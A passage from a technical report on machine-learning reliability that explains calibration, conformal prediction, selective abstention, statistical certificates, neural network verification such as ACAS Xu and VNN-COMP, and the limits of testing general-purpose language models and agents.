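| 0.50 to 0.80 | 60 | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 140 | 90% | 85% | 5 |
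| Above 0.95 | 800 | 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

ECE = Σ over bands *b* of (*n*_b / *n*) · | share right in *b* − average confidence in *b* |.

Here the ECE is 0.06 × 10 + 0.14 × 5 + 0.80 × 0.4, or about 1.6 points. The result depends on how the office draws the bands. If all the pages are in one band, average confidence is 96%, accuracy is 95% and the ECE is 1.0 point, because underconfidence in the top band cancels some of the overconfidence below it. Small bands can overstate the ECE, because they show gaps by chance even when a model is perfectly calibrated. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) therefore uses ECE only as a secondary measure. One of its main measures is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an event and what happened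 (1 if it occurred, 0 if not).

### Temperature scaling

The most common repair is *temperature scaling*. A classifier computes a raw score *z* for each possible answer and then converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every raw score by the same number, *T*:

*p*_j = exp(*z*_j / *T*) / Σ over answers *k* of exp(*z*_k / *T*).

If a page has a raw score of 3 for "invoice" and 0 for "letter", the probability of "invoice" is 95% with *T* = 1 and 88% with *T* = 1.5. The answer stays the same, because dividing both scores by *T* doesn't change which is higher. Developers choose the value of *T* that makes the recorded answers most probable on labelled cases from outside the training set.

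Temperature scaling can work very well on familiar data. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested the image classifier ConvNeXt, which was 86.2% accurate on ImageNet but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6 points. ConvNeXt and the other recent models in the study were underconfident before scaling, whereas earlier research mostly found that neural networks were overconfident.

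*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. Recalibration clearly helped image classifiers. For older types of model that predict yes or no from tables of data, no method was consistently better than leaving the probabilities unchanged. Some methods with far more adjustable settings than temperature scaling barely improved on it, because they overfitted the calibration cases.

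### Calibrated but unhelpful

If 40% of the pages in the post are invoices, a model that gives every page a 40% chance of being an invoice is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish invoices from other pages. Berta and colleagues point out that a constant prediction like this is the easiest way to calibrate any classifier.

The problem shows up in the Brier score, where lower is better. The constant model scores 0.24, while a calibrated model that gives every page a probability of either 95% or 5% scores about 0.05. In experiments by Berta and colleagues, methods that sort predictions into bands and give each band one probability often scored well on ECE but worsened the Brier score.

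A model that is calibrated on average can also be overconfident on one group of cases. Suppose it gives 500 pages a confidence of 80%. Of these, 400 are typed and it gets 360 right, while 100 are handwritten and it gets 40 right. It is right on 400 of the 500 pages, or 80%, but on only 40% of the handwritten ones, so a clerk who trusts the 80% figure for handwritten pages will accept more wrong predictions than right ones.

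*Multicalibration* requires calibration within many overlapping groups as well as overall. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes a related test, in which a second model is trained to predict the first model's errors. If it predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, that confidence is misleading in some cases. In the example, a second model could succeed just by learning to recognise handwriting.

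### Calibration after a shift

Hekler and colleagues found that distribution shift generally raises a model's confidence relative to its accuracy. This makes an overconfident model more overconfident, but partly corrects an underconfident one. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for older models and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for newer ones.

Temperature scaling on familiar data removes the underconfidence that had offset the effect of the shift. It increased the ECE of one recent model, EVA, by 1.8 and 3.4 points on photographs with the two most severe levels of artificial damage. Hekler and colleagues also warn against applying results from web photographs to medicine. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks, an older family of designs, were consistently better calibrated than the newer transformers.

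*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 420 models trained on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners, hospitals and countries. Models that started from a large general-purpose image model were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, before and after the shift. Averaging several models also improved calibration.

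For single models, Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective fix was to expand the calibration set by about 10% with photographs of textures unrelated to the task. Plain temperature scaling then did at least as well as a method designed for shift. The textures probably raise *T* and so lower confidence on everything, which would explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. When the researchers averaged several models, adding textures often made results worse, and the best approach was to calibrate each model normally before averaging.

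Formal guarantees need assumptions about the shift. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), multicalibration can carry over to a new population under covariate shift, but only if the functions used in calibration can closely approximate how much more or less common each input is in that population.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most widely used version, *split* conformal prediction. Suppose the office now sorts its post into invoices, letters, forms and memos, and can accept sets that omit the right answer 10% of the time.

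1. Take 99 labelled pages that the model has not trained on. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each page a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its right answer. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new page, include every answer whose score would be at most 0.70, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.30.

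If the model gives a new page 55% for invoice, 35% for form, 7% for letter and 3% for memo, the prediction set is {invoice, form}. If it gives 96% for invoice, the set is just {invoice}. With *n* calibration cases and a tolerated miss rate α, the cut-off is their *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets out the proof, which depends only on ranks. If the new page's right answer were known, its score could be ranked with the other 99. When all 100 pages come from the same population, the new page's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st (the lowest) to 100th. If it ranks from 1st to 90th, at most 89 of the calibration scores are below it, so it doesn't exceed the cut-off and the set contains the right answer. If it ranks 91st or higher, at least 90 calibration scores are below it and the set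 omits the right answer. The chance that the set contains the right answer is therefore 90 in 100, and ties can only increase it.

The proof requires no assumption about the model, so the guarantee holds even if the training data are terrible, but the sets become less useful. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores are random noise, the sets are random collections of answers, large enough to contain the right one 90% of the time. Good training data make the sets smaller. The guarantee depends on the calibration cases, which need correct labels because the sets cover whatever answers the clerk recorded.

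The 90% is also an average over the sets of calibration cases the office might have drawn. With 99 pages, the true figure varies around 90% from one set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. With 999 pages, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

The same method works for numerical predictions. If a model predicts the fall in a patient's blood pressure and the 90th smallest of 99 errors is 8 units, each prediction becomes a range from 8 units below the predicted value to 8 units above it.

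### Coverage for groups and individuals

The set's *coverage* is the share of cases in which it contains the right answer. A 90% guarantee holds even if coverage is 95% for 90% of people and 45% for the other 10%, because 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give a more extreme example, in which a doctor's predictions have 95% coverage overall but are wrong for every patient under 25.

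A patient would prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them, but Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that no useful method can give one without assumptions about the population. If inputs vary continuously, as age and blood pressure do, the data almost never include another patient with exactly the same values. Outcomes could change abruptly at those values, and the data would not show it. To maintain the guarantee at every point, a method would have to give ranges of infinite average length at almost every point.

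Weakening the guarantee helps only a little. Suppose a hospital wants 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of its patients. It can get this by demanding 99.5% coverage overall, but the ranges would be very wide. Even if every miss fell in one such group, the group's miss rate would be at most 0.5% / 10% = 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if it has to protect every group of that size without further assumptions.

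Hospitals and offices usually care about particular groups that they can name in advance. The office can calibrate handwritten and typed pages separately, which gives each its own 90% guarantee. It needs at least nine labelled calibration pages of each kind, because with fewer the required score lies beyond the end of the list and the set has to include every answer. It may also need to calibrate each type of document separately, because Han and colleagues stress that success on average does not guarantee success in every class.

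A better score can also reduce the imbalance without anyone having to specify the groups. Angelopoulos and Bates report that the simple score above tends to give too little coverage to hard groups and too much to easy ones. Their alternative score is the sum of the answers' probabilities, added from the most probable answer down to the right one.

### Conformal prediction under shift

The rank argument fails if new pages come from a different population, because a new score may then be more likely to rank near the top. Correia and Louizos (2025) note in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that no guarantee is possible for arbitrary changes. For some kinds of change, the office can restore coverage by weighting the calibration cases unequally when it computes the cut-off.

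| What the office knows | How it weights the calibration cases | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Only the inputs changed (covariate shift) | By how much more common each input has become | The right answers are unchanged, the old data include every kind of new input, and the weights are accurate |
| Only the frequency of each answer changed (label shift) | By how much more common each answer has become | Each type of page looks as it did before, every answer occurs in the old data, and the new frequencies are known |
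| Roughly how the data are drifting | By fixed weights, such as more for recent pages | The weights match the actual drift reasonably well |
| Nothing, but it has unlabelled new pages | By weights that minimise a bound on the average error in coverage | The bound is tight enough to be informative |

*Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) sets out the first two conditions for label shift and treats the change in frequencies as known. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) introduced the fixed weights. The last method comes from Correia and Louizos. The right answer for an unlabelled page is unknown, but its score must lie between the lowest and highest scores among the possible answers, which limits how far coverage can have moved. Correia and Louizos acknowledge that these limits may be loose.

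*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) proves a limit that applies without such conditions. If a method has no labels from the new population and must guarantee coverage of 1 − α however the answers relate to the inputs, then in the worst case its prediction sets contain on average at least a fraction 1 − α of all possible answers. For 90% coverage and four types of document, that is an average of at least 3.6 types per set. This limit parallels the result that unlabelled pages alone can't reveal a model's accuracy.

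Doula also describes a way to calibrate after a change of equipment. Suppose the office buys a new scanner and scans the same unlabelled pages on both machines. It can use these pairs to train a program that converts old scans into imitations of new ones. It then converts its old labelled scans and calibrates on the results. The imitations will be imperfect, so the method compares the model's uncertainty on them with its uncertainty on real scans from the new machine. It takes the largest amount by which the imitations look easier, adds a margin for chance, and subtracts the total from the tolerated miss rate. If the tolerated rate is 10% and the total is 4 percentage points, the office calibrates for 6%.

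With 1,000 unlabelled scans of each kind, Doula's formula adds a margin for chance of about 9.4 points at 95% confidence, even if the imitations are perfect. That is nearly all of a 10% tolerance. With 10,000 of each, the margin is about 3 points. The method also assumes that when the real scans are harder than the imitations, the model is correspondingly less confident about them. If the model is confidently wrong about them, the correction will be too small.

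### Declining to answer

In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains or refers the case to a person. In the calibration table, with a threshold of 0.80, the model answers 940 of the 1,000 pages and makes 26 errors, an error rate of 2.8%. With a threshold of 0.95, it answers 800 pages and makes 5 errors, a rate of 0.6%. The office can choose between the two thresholds by comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a clerk's time.

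With perfect ranking, all 50 errors would have been at the bottom of the list, and the model could have answered the other 950 pages without error. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between real and perfect performance to five causes: cases that are ambiguous even to the best possible model, a model too weak for the task, errors in ranking, chance variation from testing on a finite sample, and other problems such as imperfect training and distribution shift. Labelling each case more than once and using training methods that tolerate wrong labels can help with ambiguity caused by labelling noise, and a larger validation set makes the threshold more reliable.

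Calibration does little to improve the ranking. If a repair changes the confidences but keeps their order, and the office resets its threshold to answer the same number of pages, it will answer the same pages as before. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two possible answers. In tests on photographs in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that it greatly improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because the networks' disagreements added information about which cases were doubtful. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, describes a method that needs less computation and compares versions of one network saved at different points in its training.

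Rabanser shows that a dishonest operator can also abuse abstention by lowering a model's confidence on chosen cases to deny service, while the model's accuracy stays high. A calibration audit can help detect this, since the model will be right far more often on those cases than its stated confidence suggests.

### How many answered cases a certificate needs

The office chose its thresholds after looking at the test pages, so it needs fresh pages to show that the model is accurate enough on the pages it answers. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many are needed. Its certificate states that at least 90% of answers are right, and the whole procedure may issue a false certificate at most 5% of the time. The model passes if the exact binomial upper bound on its error rate is no more than 10%.

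Suppose the model's true error rate on the pages it answers is 5%. With 179 answered pages, it passes if it makes at most 11 errors, which happens about 81% of the time. If the office wants separate certificates for several groups, such as suppliers or types of document, it must divide the 5% allowance among them, so each group needs more pages for the same 80% chance of passing.

| Groups certified at once | Answered cases needed in each | Total |
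|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

The number of groups matters much less than the margin between the true error rate and the limit. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, fifty groups need 13,407 answered cases each, or about 670,000 in total. A better model, or a stricter threshold that lowers the error rate among answered cases, can therefore reduce labelling far more than merging groups can.

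Priye and colleagues applied the method to four systems, each with a fixed supply of labelled cases. The table shows the share of all cases that each system could answer under a certificate. The first figure in each cell is for one certificate covering everything, and the second for separate certificates for the smallest groups.

| System | Groups | Target 70% right | Target 80% right | Target 90% right |
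|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing software tools | 4 | 100% / 84% | 79% / 41% | 17% / 9% |
| Comment moderation | 5 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 91% | 97% / 85% |
| Skin-lesion classification | 7 | 100% / 81% | 100% / 72% | 52% / 46% |
| Film recommendation | 18 | 100% / 86% | 65% / 47% | 32% / 4% |

These figures describe one trained model per system, and the tool-choosing test covered single requests rather than long tasks.

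An organisation with too few cases per group can merge some of the groups. In simulations, if a planner knew every group's true error rate, the best merger would let the model answer an average of 15.7 percentage points more cases than merging into groups of roughly equal size. When the planner had to estimate those rates, the gain fell to 0.5 points, because the planner favoured groups that by chance had low error rates in the sample. Proposing mergers on one set of labels and choosing between them on another raised the gain to 6.0 points, but the median advantage over equal-sized groups formed in random order was still zero.

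A merger that is statistically useful may also make no sense to users. In a test on requests to a digital assistant, allowing only mergers within the same subject area reduced the share of certified answers by 17 to 25 percentage points. Legally protected groups, or suppliers with separate contracts, may have to stay separate however many more labels that requires.

### Certificates and abstention under shift

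A certificate applies to the population that supplied its test cases. Priye and colleagues changed that population in experiments with requests to a digital assistant. When *out-of-scope* requests, which fit none of the assistant's functions, rose to 30% of the total, only 75.3% of the answers given under the original thresholds were right. Reweighting the calibration cases to match the exact new proportions raised this to 93.5%, but the assistant then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it answered 68.7% of requests, and 86.7% of those answers were right, below the 90% target.

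The second change kept the requests the same but made some confident, correct answers wrong, as a change in company policy might. Reweighting can't help because the inputs haven't changed. When 5% of such answers became wrong, using fresh labels restored the share of right answers to 91.3%, with the assistant answering 51.7% of requests. At 10%, Priye and colleagues could not certify any threshold, so the assistant answered no requests and people would have to handle them all.

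Without new labels, abstention can fail more dangerously. Rabanser and Papernot tested selective prediction on artificially damaged photographs and on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. The more the test data differed from the training data, the further accuracy among the answered cases fell below what perfect ranking would achieve. The models became "over-confidently wrong", so a threshold no longer separated easy cases from hard ones. Shortcuts can have the same effect, as when the CelebA models confidently labelled the blond men as not blond.

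### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If confidence becomes unreliable on unfamiliar pages, the office might try to detect those pages first. A detector scores how unfamiliar each page is, for example by its distance from the most similar training pages, and the office sends the highest-scoring pages to a clerk.

Conformal prediction can limit the false alarms. The office scores 99 familiar pages that the detector has not trained on, then flags any new page that scores above the 95th smallest of those scores. By the same rank argument, it will flag at most 5% of familiar pages on average. But this doesn't limit how many unfamiliar pages the detector accepts. In the RVL-CDIP audit, even the best retrained model accepted about half of the documents that didn't belong. If unfamiliar pages are rare, most of the flagged pages may still be familiar ones, just as most sepsis alarms were false.

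A detector can be learned from familiar pages only if there are limits on what unfamiliar pages can look like. Any detector that accepts most familiar pages must accept some range of inputs, and without such limits the unfamiliar pages could all fall within that range. Adding familiar pages would not help, because they contain no information about where the unfamiliar ones lie. If some unfamiliar pages are identical to familiar ones, as when a new type of form reuses an old layout, even a detector trained on unlimited examples of both will make mistakes.

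A detector can learn to tell unfamiliar pages from familiar ones if the two kinds don't overlap, unfamiliar pages occur only where familiar ones are rare, and the detector is flexible enough to draw the boundary between them. It then has to learn where familiar pages are common, and more and better training data do help with that. This is still difficult for scanned images because they can vary in so many ways. Examples of unfamiliar pages can replace some of these assumptions, but only for the kinds of page they represent. For example, an office that uses sheet music and court filings as its unfamiliar examples has little evidence about how the detector will handle a restaurant menu.

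A detector of unfamiliar pages can also reject correct predictions and accept wrong ones. The new scanner's greyer pages may look unfamiliar even though the model labels them correctly. The payment reminders that Cardiff treats as invoices look exactly like the ones in Leeds, so the detector will accept them and the model will mislabel them.

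## Proving properties for whole ranges of inputs

Test-set bounds, conformal sets and certificates for answered cases all limit how often a model is wrong. For some neural networks, a computer can also prove that a certain kind of error never happens anywhere in a stated region of inputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the general form of such a claim:

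for every input *x*, if *P*(*x*) is true, then *Q*(*f*(*x*)) is true,

where *P* describes the region and *Q* the permitted outputs. The proof works from the network's finished parameters, so it needs no test cases and no assumption about how common each input is. It also holds however bad the training data were.

### Bounds for a tiny network

Suppose a network reads two sensors, *x* and *y*, and its output sets a valve that must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. The network uses the function relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

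output = relu(*x* − *y*) − ½ · relu(*x* + *y*).

In normal operation, *x* is between 0.9 and 1.1, and *y* is between −0.1 and 0.1. *Interval bound propagation* calculates the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity, one layer at a time.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit, relu(*x* − *y*) | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 |
| Second hidden unit, relu(*x* + *y*) | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 |
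| Output | 0.8 − ½ × 1.2 = 0.2 | 1.2 − ½ × 0.8 = 0.8 |

This proves that the output is between 0.2 and 0.8. The bounds are *sound*, meaning no input in the region can produce an output outside them, but loose, because the true range is 0.3 to 0.7. An output of 0.2 would need the first unit at its lowest, where *x* is 0.9, and the second at its highest, where *x* is 1.1. The method treats the units separately, so it allows for this impossible combination. The valve is safe, but these bounds are too loose to prove it.

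Splitting the region narrows the bounds. If the range of *x* is cut in half and bounds are calculated for each half, the combined bounds run from 0.25 to 0.75, which is just enough. Ten slices of *x* give 0.29 to 0.71. Halving the range of *y* doesn't narrow the bounds, because the impossible combinations involve two values of *x* but only one of *y*. Each slice requires another calculation, and the number of slices grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into ten makes 100,000 pieces, and halving each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph makes 2^3,072.

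Training can also make the bounds tighter. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found that interval bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, but that they become tighter if training also penalises the worst output they allow. Computing the bounds takes only two passes through the network, but *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that the training is sensitive to its settings.

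### Exact answers

In the valve network, both hidden units stay positive over the whole region, so relu has no effect and the output is 0.5*x* − 1.5*y*. That formula gives the exact range without any splitting. Exact answers are harder to get when a unit's input can be positive or negative within the region, because the unit then follows two different formulas. With *n* such units there can be 2^*n* combinations to check.

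The leading tools avoid most of these combinations by bounding each such unit's output between straight lines. If *z* can be anywhere from −1 to 1, for example, relu(*z*) is at least 0 and at most (*z* + 1)/2. The tools carry these lines, instead of plain numbers, through the network, which preserves some of the connection between units that share an input. They combine the bounds with a search called *branch-and-bound*.

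1. Calculate bounds on the output. If they satisfy the property, it is proved for this region.
2. If they don't, look for a counterexample. The claim that the valve's output is always at least 0.35 fails at *x* = 0.9 and *y* = 0.1, where the output is 0.3.
3. If neither step gives an answer, split the region, or consider the positive and negative cases of one unit separately, and repeat for each part.

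A method is *complete* if it can prove every true property. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known complete method can take exponentially long in the worst case. In practice, a tool stops at a time limit and may return "inconclusive" instead of "proved" or "refuted".

### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their exact solver on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up turning advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which might not fit on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: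 "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

The solver, Reluplex, extends a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets a hidden unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the mismatches one by one, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to resolve the rest. The researchers checked ten properties, including these five.

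| Property | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are better) | Proved for 41 networks in about 110 hours in total; no answer for 4 |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested, in about 8 hours in total |
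| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for one network in about 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Refuted for one network in about 11 hours |

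The counterexample to the last property confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had already shown. The team planned to correct it by retraining, which was possible because the table gives the right answer for any encounter. An office that processes invoices has no such table, so it has to ask a clerk for the right answer when an invoice is misread.

These networks are now an easy test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools answered all 186 questions about the same ten properties within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

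### Randomized smoothing

For large image classifiers there is another approach, which changes the classifier to make a guarantee easier. *Randomized smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the image can change before that answer could change. If the most common answer has a probability of at least *p* under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the answer is stable within a distance of

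*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily. If 99% of one image's copies get the answer "invoice", a small change to the image can't push that share below half.

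Nobody knows *p* exactly, so the guarantee is probabilistic. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the classifier labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "invoice". The exact binomial bound used for test sets gives 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 0.993, which makes *R* about 0.62. If 100,000 copies all agree, *R* rises only to about 0.95. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the computing required as the method's main weakness, since even an ordinary prediction takes many runs. More noise also widens the radius, but it hides details in the image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several results that point to an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

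With smoothing, Cohen and colleagues could certify the right answer within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet photographs. No other method at the time could certify anything on ImageNet. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input, shifts each value by only about a third of one brightness level out of 255.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year, and eleven entered in 2026. The networks in 2026 ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

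| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps a simulated drone stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | The prediction stays in range, or moves the right way, as readings change | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | The predicted settings break physical limits by no more than a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
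| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives tiny pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | The same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | The same, for between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Networks can evidently be hard to verify for reasons other than size. The competition's winner answered every question about VGG16 but left more than a third of those about the transformers unanswered, though the transformers were over a thousand times smaller and had only two or three layers. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain more complicated operations than relu.

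Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but it's hard to know how reliable they are. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The benchmark leaves out most images with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result. Vibecheck, built by its developers in two months with an AI coding tool, had none and came second. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that separate software can check.

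Networks trained to be provable are also less accurate. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Bazinet and colleagues tested classified 94% of photographs correctly. One trained to be provable classified 83.5% correctly, and for 66.0% α,β-CROWN could prove that the network would still give the correct label if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and its labels could be proved correct over that larger range for 35.5%.

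### What the proofs leave out

Most proofs about image classifiers concern *local robustness*, which means that every input within a small distance of a given input gets the same label. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines it by comparing the network's output for nearby inputs with its output for the given input, not with the correct label. If the office's model labels a scan of a handwritten invoice "letter", a proof of robustness around that scan guarantees that the model will also label every scan within that distance "letter".

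Developers can restrict the claim to test images that the model labels correctly, as the CIFAR-10 figures do, but the claim then relies on the recorded labels and covers only inputs close to those images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls this practice "data as specification" and points out that the region around each image is tiny. If a clerk places the same invoice a millimetre further left on the scanner, pixels along every printed edge change from white to black, and the new scan falls outside the region.

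It would be more useful to prove that a car's camera system detects every pedestrian, but someone would first have to define mathematically which grids of pixel values show a pedestrian. Nobody can write that definition, and *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) argues that specifying the inputs properly is no easier than programming a solution by hand.

Researchers have tried to get around this with a second network. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a separately trained network that recognises stop signs replaces the missing definition. *Generate and Verify* (2020) instead uses a network that turns a description of a scene into an image, so the region can be defined as a range of scenes. Either way, the proof is only as reliable as the second network, which also learned its task from examples. The 2022 paper therefore recommends training the second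 network on different data, so the two networks don't share systematic errors.

The region also has to contain the inputs that occur in practice. If the first sensor drifts to 1.3 while the second reads −0.1, the valve network's output is 0.8, and the proof doesn't apply because it covers readings only up to 1.1. Ordinary software can catch this by checking both readings before using the output. But it can't check whether an image belongs to the set of real street scenes, since that set has no formula either. Expanding the region to all possible images wouldn't solve this, because almost all of them are noise. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) expresses doubt that verification can produce useful results for image networks without a better description of the input.

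Proofs about text have a similar problem. One competition benchmark uses sentences in which users ask a chatbot whether it is human, or ask for medical advice. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proofs cover only a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. A counterexample may be a set of numbers that no sentence produces.

Finally, a property proved for a network with exact arithmetic may not hold when the network runs on a real computer, because computers round numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove this in *No Soundness in the Real World*.

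### Rules that engineers can write down

Defenders of verification can accept most of this but reply that many control systems don't have the pedestrian problem. Their inputs are a few physical quantities with known ranges, and engineers can state what must never happen without consulting any data. For example, a power line must not exceed its maximum load, and an aircraft must turn if another is straight ahead. Collins Aerospace, which supplied the benchmark on aircraft parts, considers such checks crucial for showing that a network has no unintended functions, as aviation authorities require before approval.

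Testing alone would give much weaker evidence for these rules. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier tests of the collision-avoidance system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had ended badly, the tests would only support a failure rate of at most 2 in a million for encounters like the simulated ones. A proof covers all cases in the region, including rare ones.

A formally stated property can still be the wrong requirement. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex showed that 35 networks violated it. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

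Proving a set of properties may also not guarantee what people want from the system. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that the ten properties concern single outputs, whereas avoiding a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft responds. They started from every possible near-collision, meaning two aircraft at the same height within 500 feet, and worked backwards second by second to see whether the networks' advice could have led to it. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. Even so, they found encounters in which the prototype's advice leads to a collision. They could prove safety only for a version that rounds its inputs, and only under stricter limits on the aircraft's own speed.

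## Testing general-purpose language models and agents

The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers and choose between five pieces of advice, but a general-purpose language model accepts any text. People use it to write programs, answer medical questions and book flights. Developers first train it to continue text from a large part of the internet, which is more than anyone can review. They can't define in advance the population of cases it will be used on, and their test questions may already be in its training data.

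### Too much to read, too many uses to list

Seven volunteers took about two years to check the 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP. The largest model in the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues is small by current standards, but it trained on the equivalent of about 156 million documents, if the poisoned ones were of average length. At 30 seconds per document, one person would need over 700 years of full-time work to read all of that text. Filters and random samples can find common faults in it, but they will miss most rare ones.

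Suppose the office replaces its classifier with an agent, built on a general-purpose model, that reads each page, files it, drafts a reply and pays the invoices. The model's developer can't supply an error rate for this work, because no benchmark is a random sample of everything people might ask. A score on 1,000 benchmark questions supports a claim only about questions chosen in the same way. The score alone doesn't show what Mukundan and colleagues call *external validity*, meaning that the evidence also holds for the people, circumstances, period and workflow in which an institution will use the system.

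The office can supply part of that evidence itself, because its post is a defined population. Testing the agent's filing on 1,000 labelled recent pages gives the same guarantee as for any other model, and the office does not need to know anything about the training data. The pages are also unlikely to be in it, because they are recent and private.

A test result applies only to the configuration tested. Pan and colleagues advise documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model or tool and retesting whatever the change affects. They also say that testing the language model alone isn't enough, because a system can fail even when no single component appears to have failed. For example, a maintenance assistant may retrieve an outdated procedure, the model may present it as current, and a technician may follow it.

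### SWE-bench Verified

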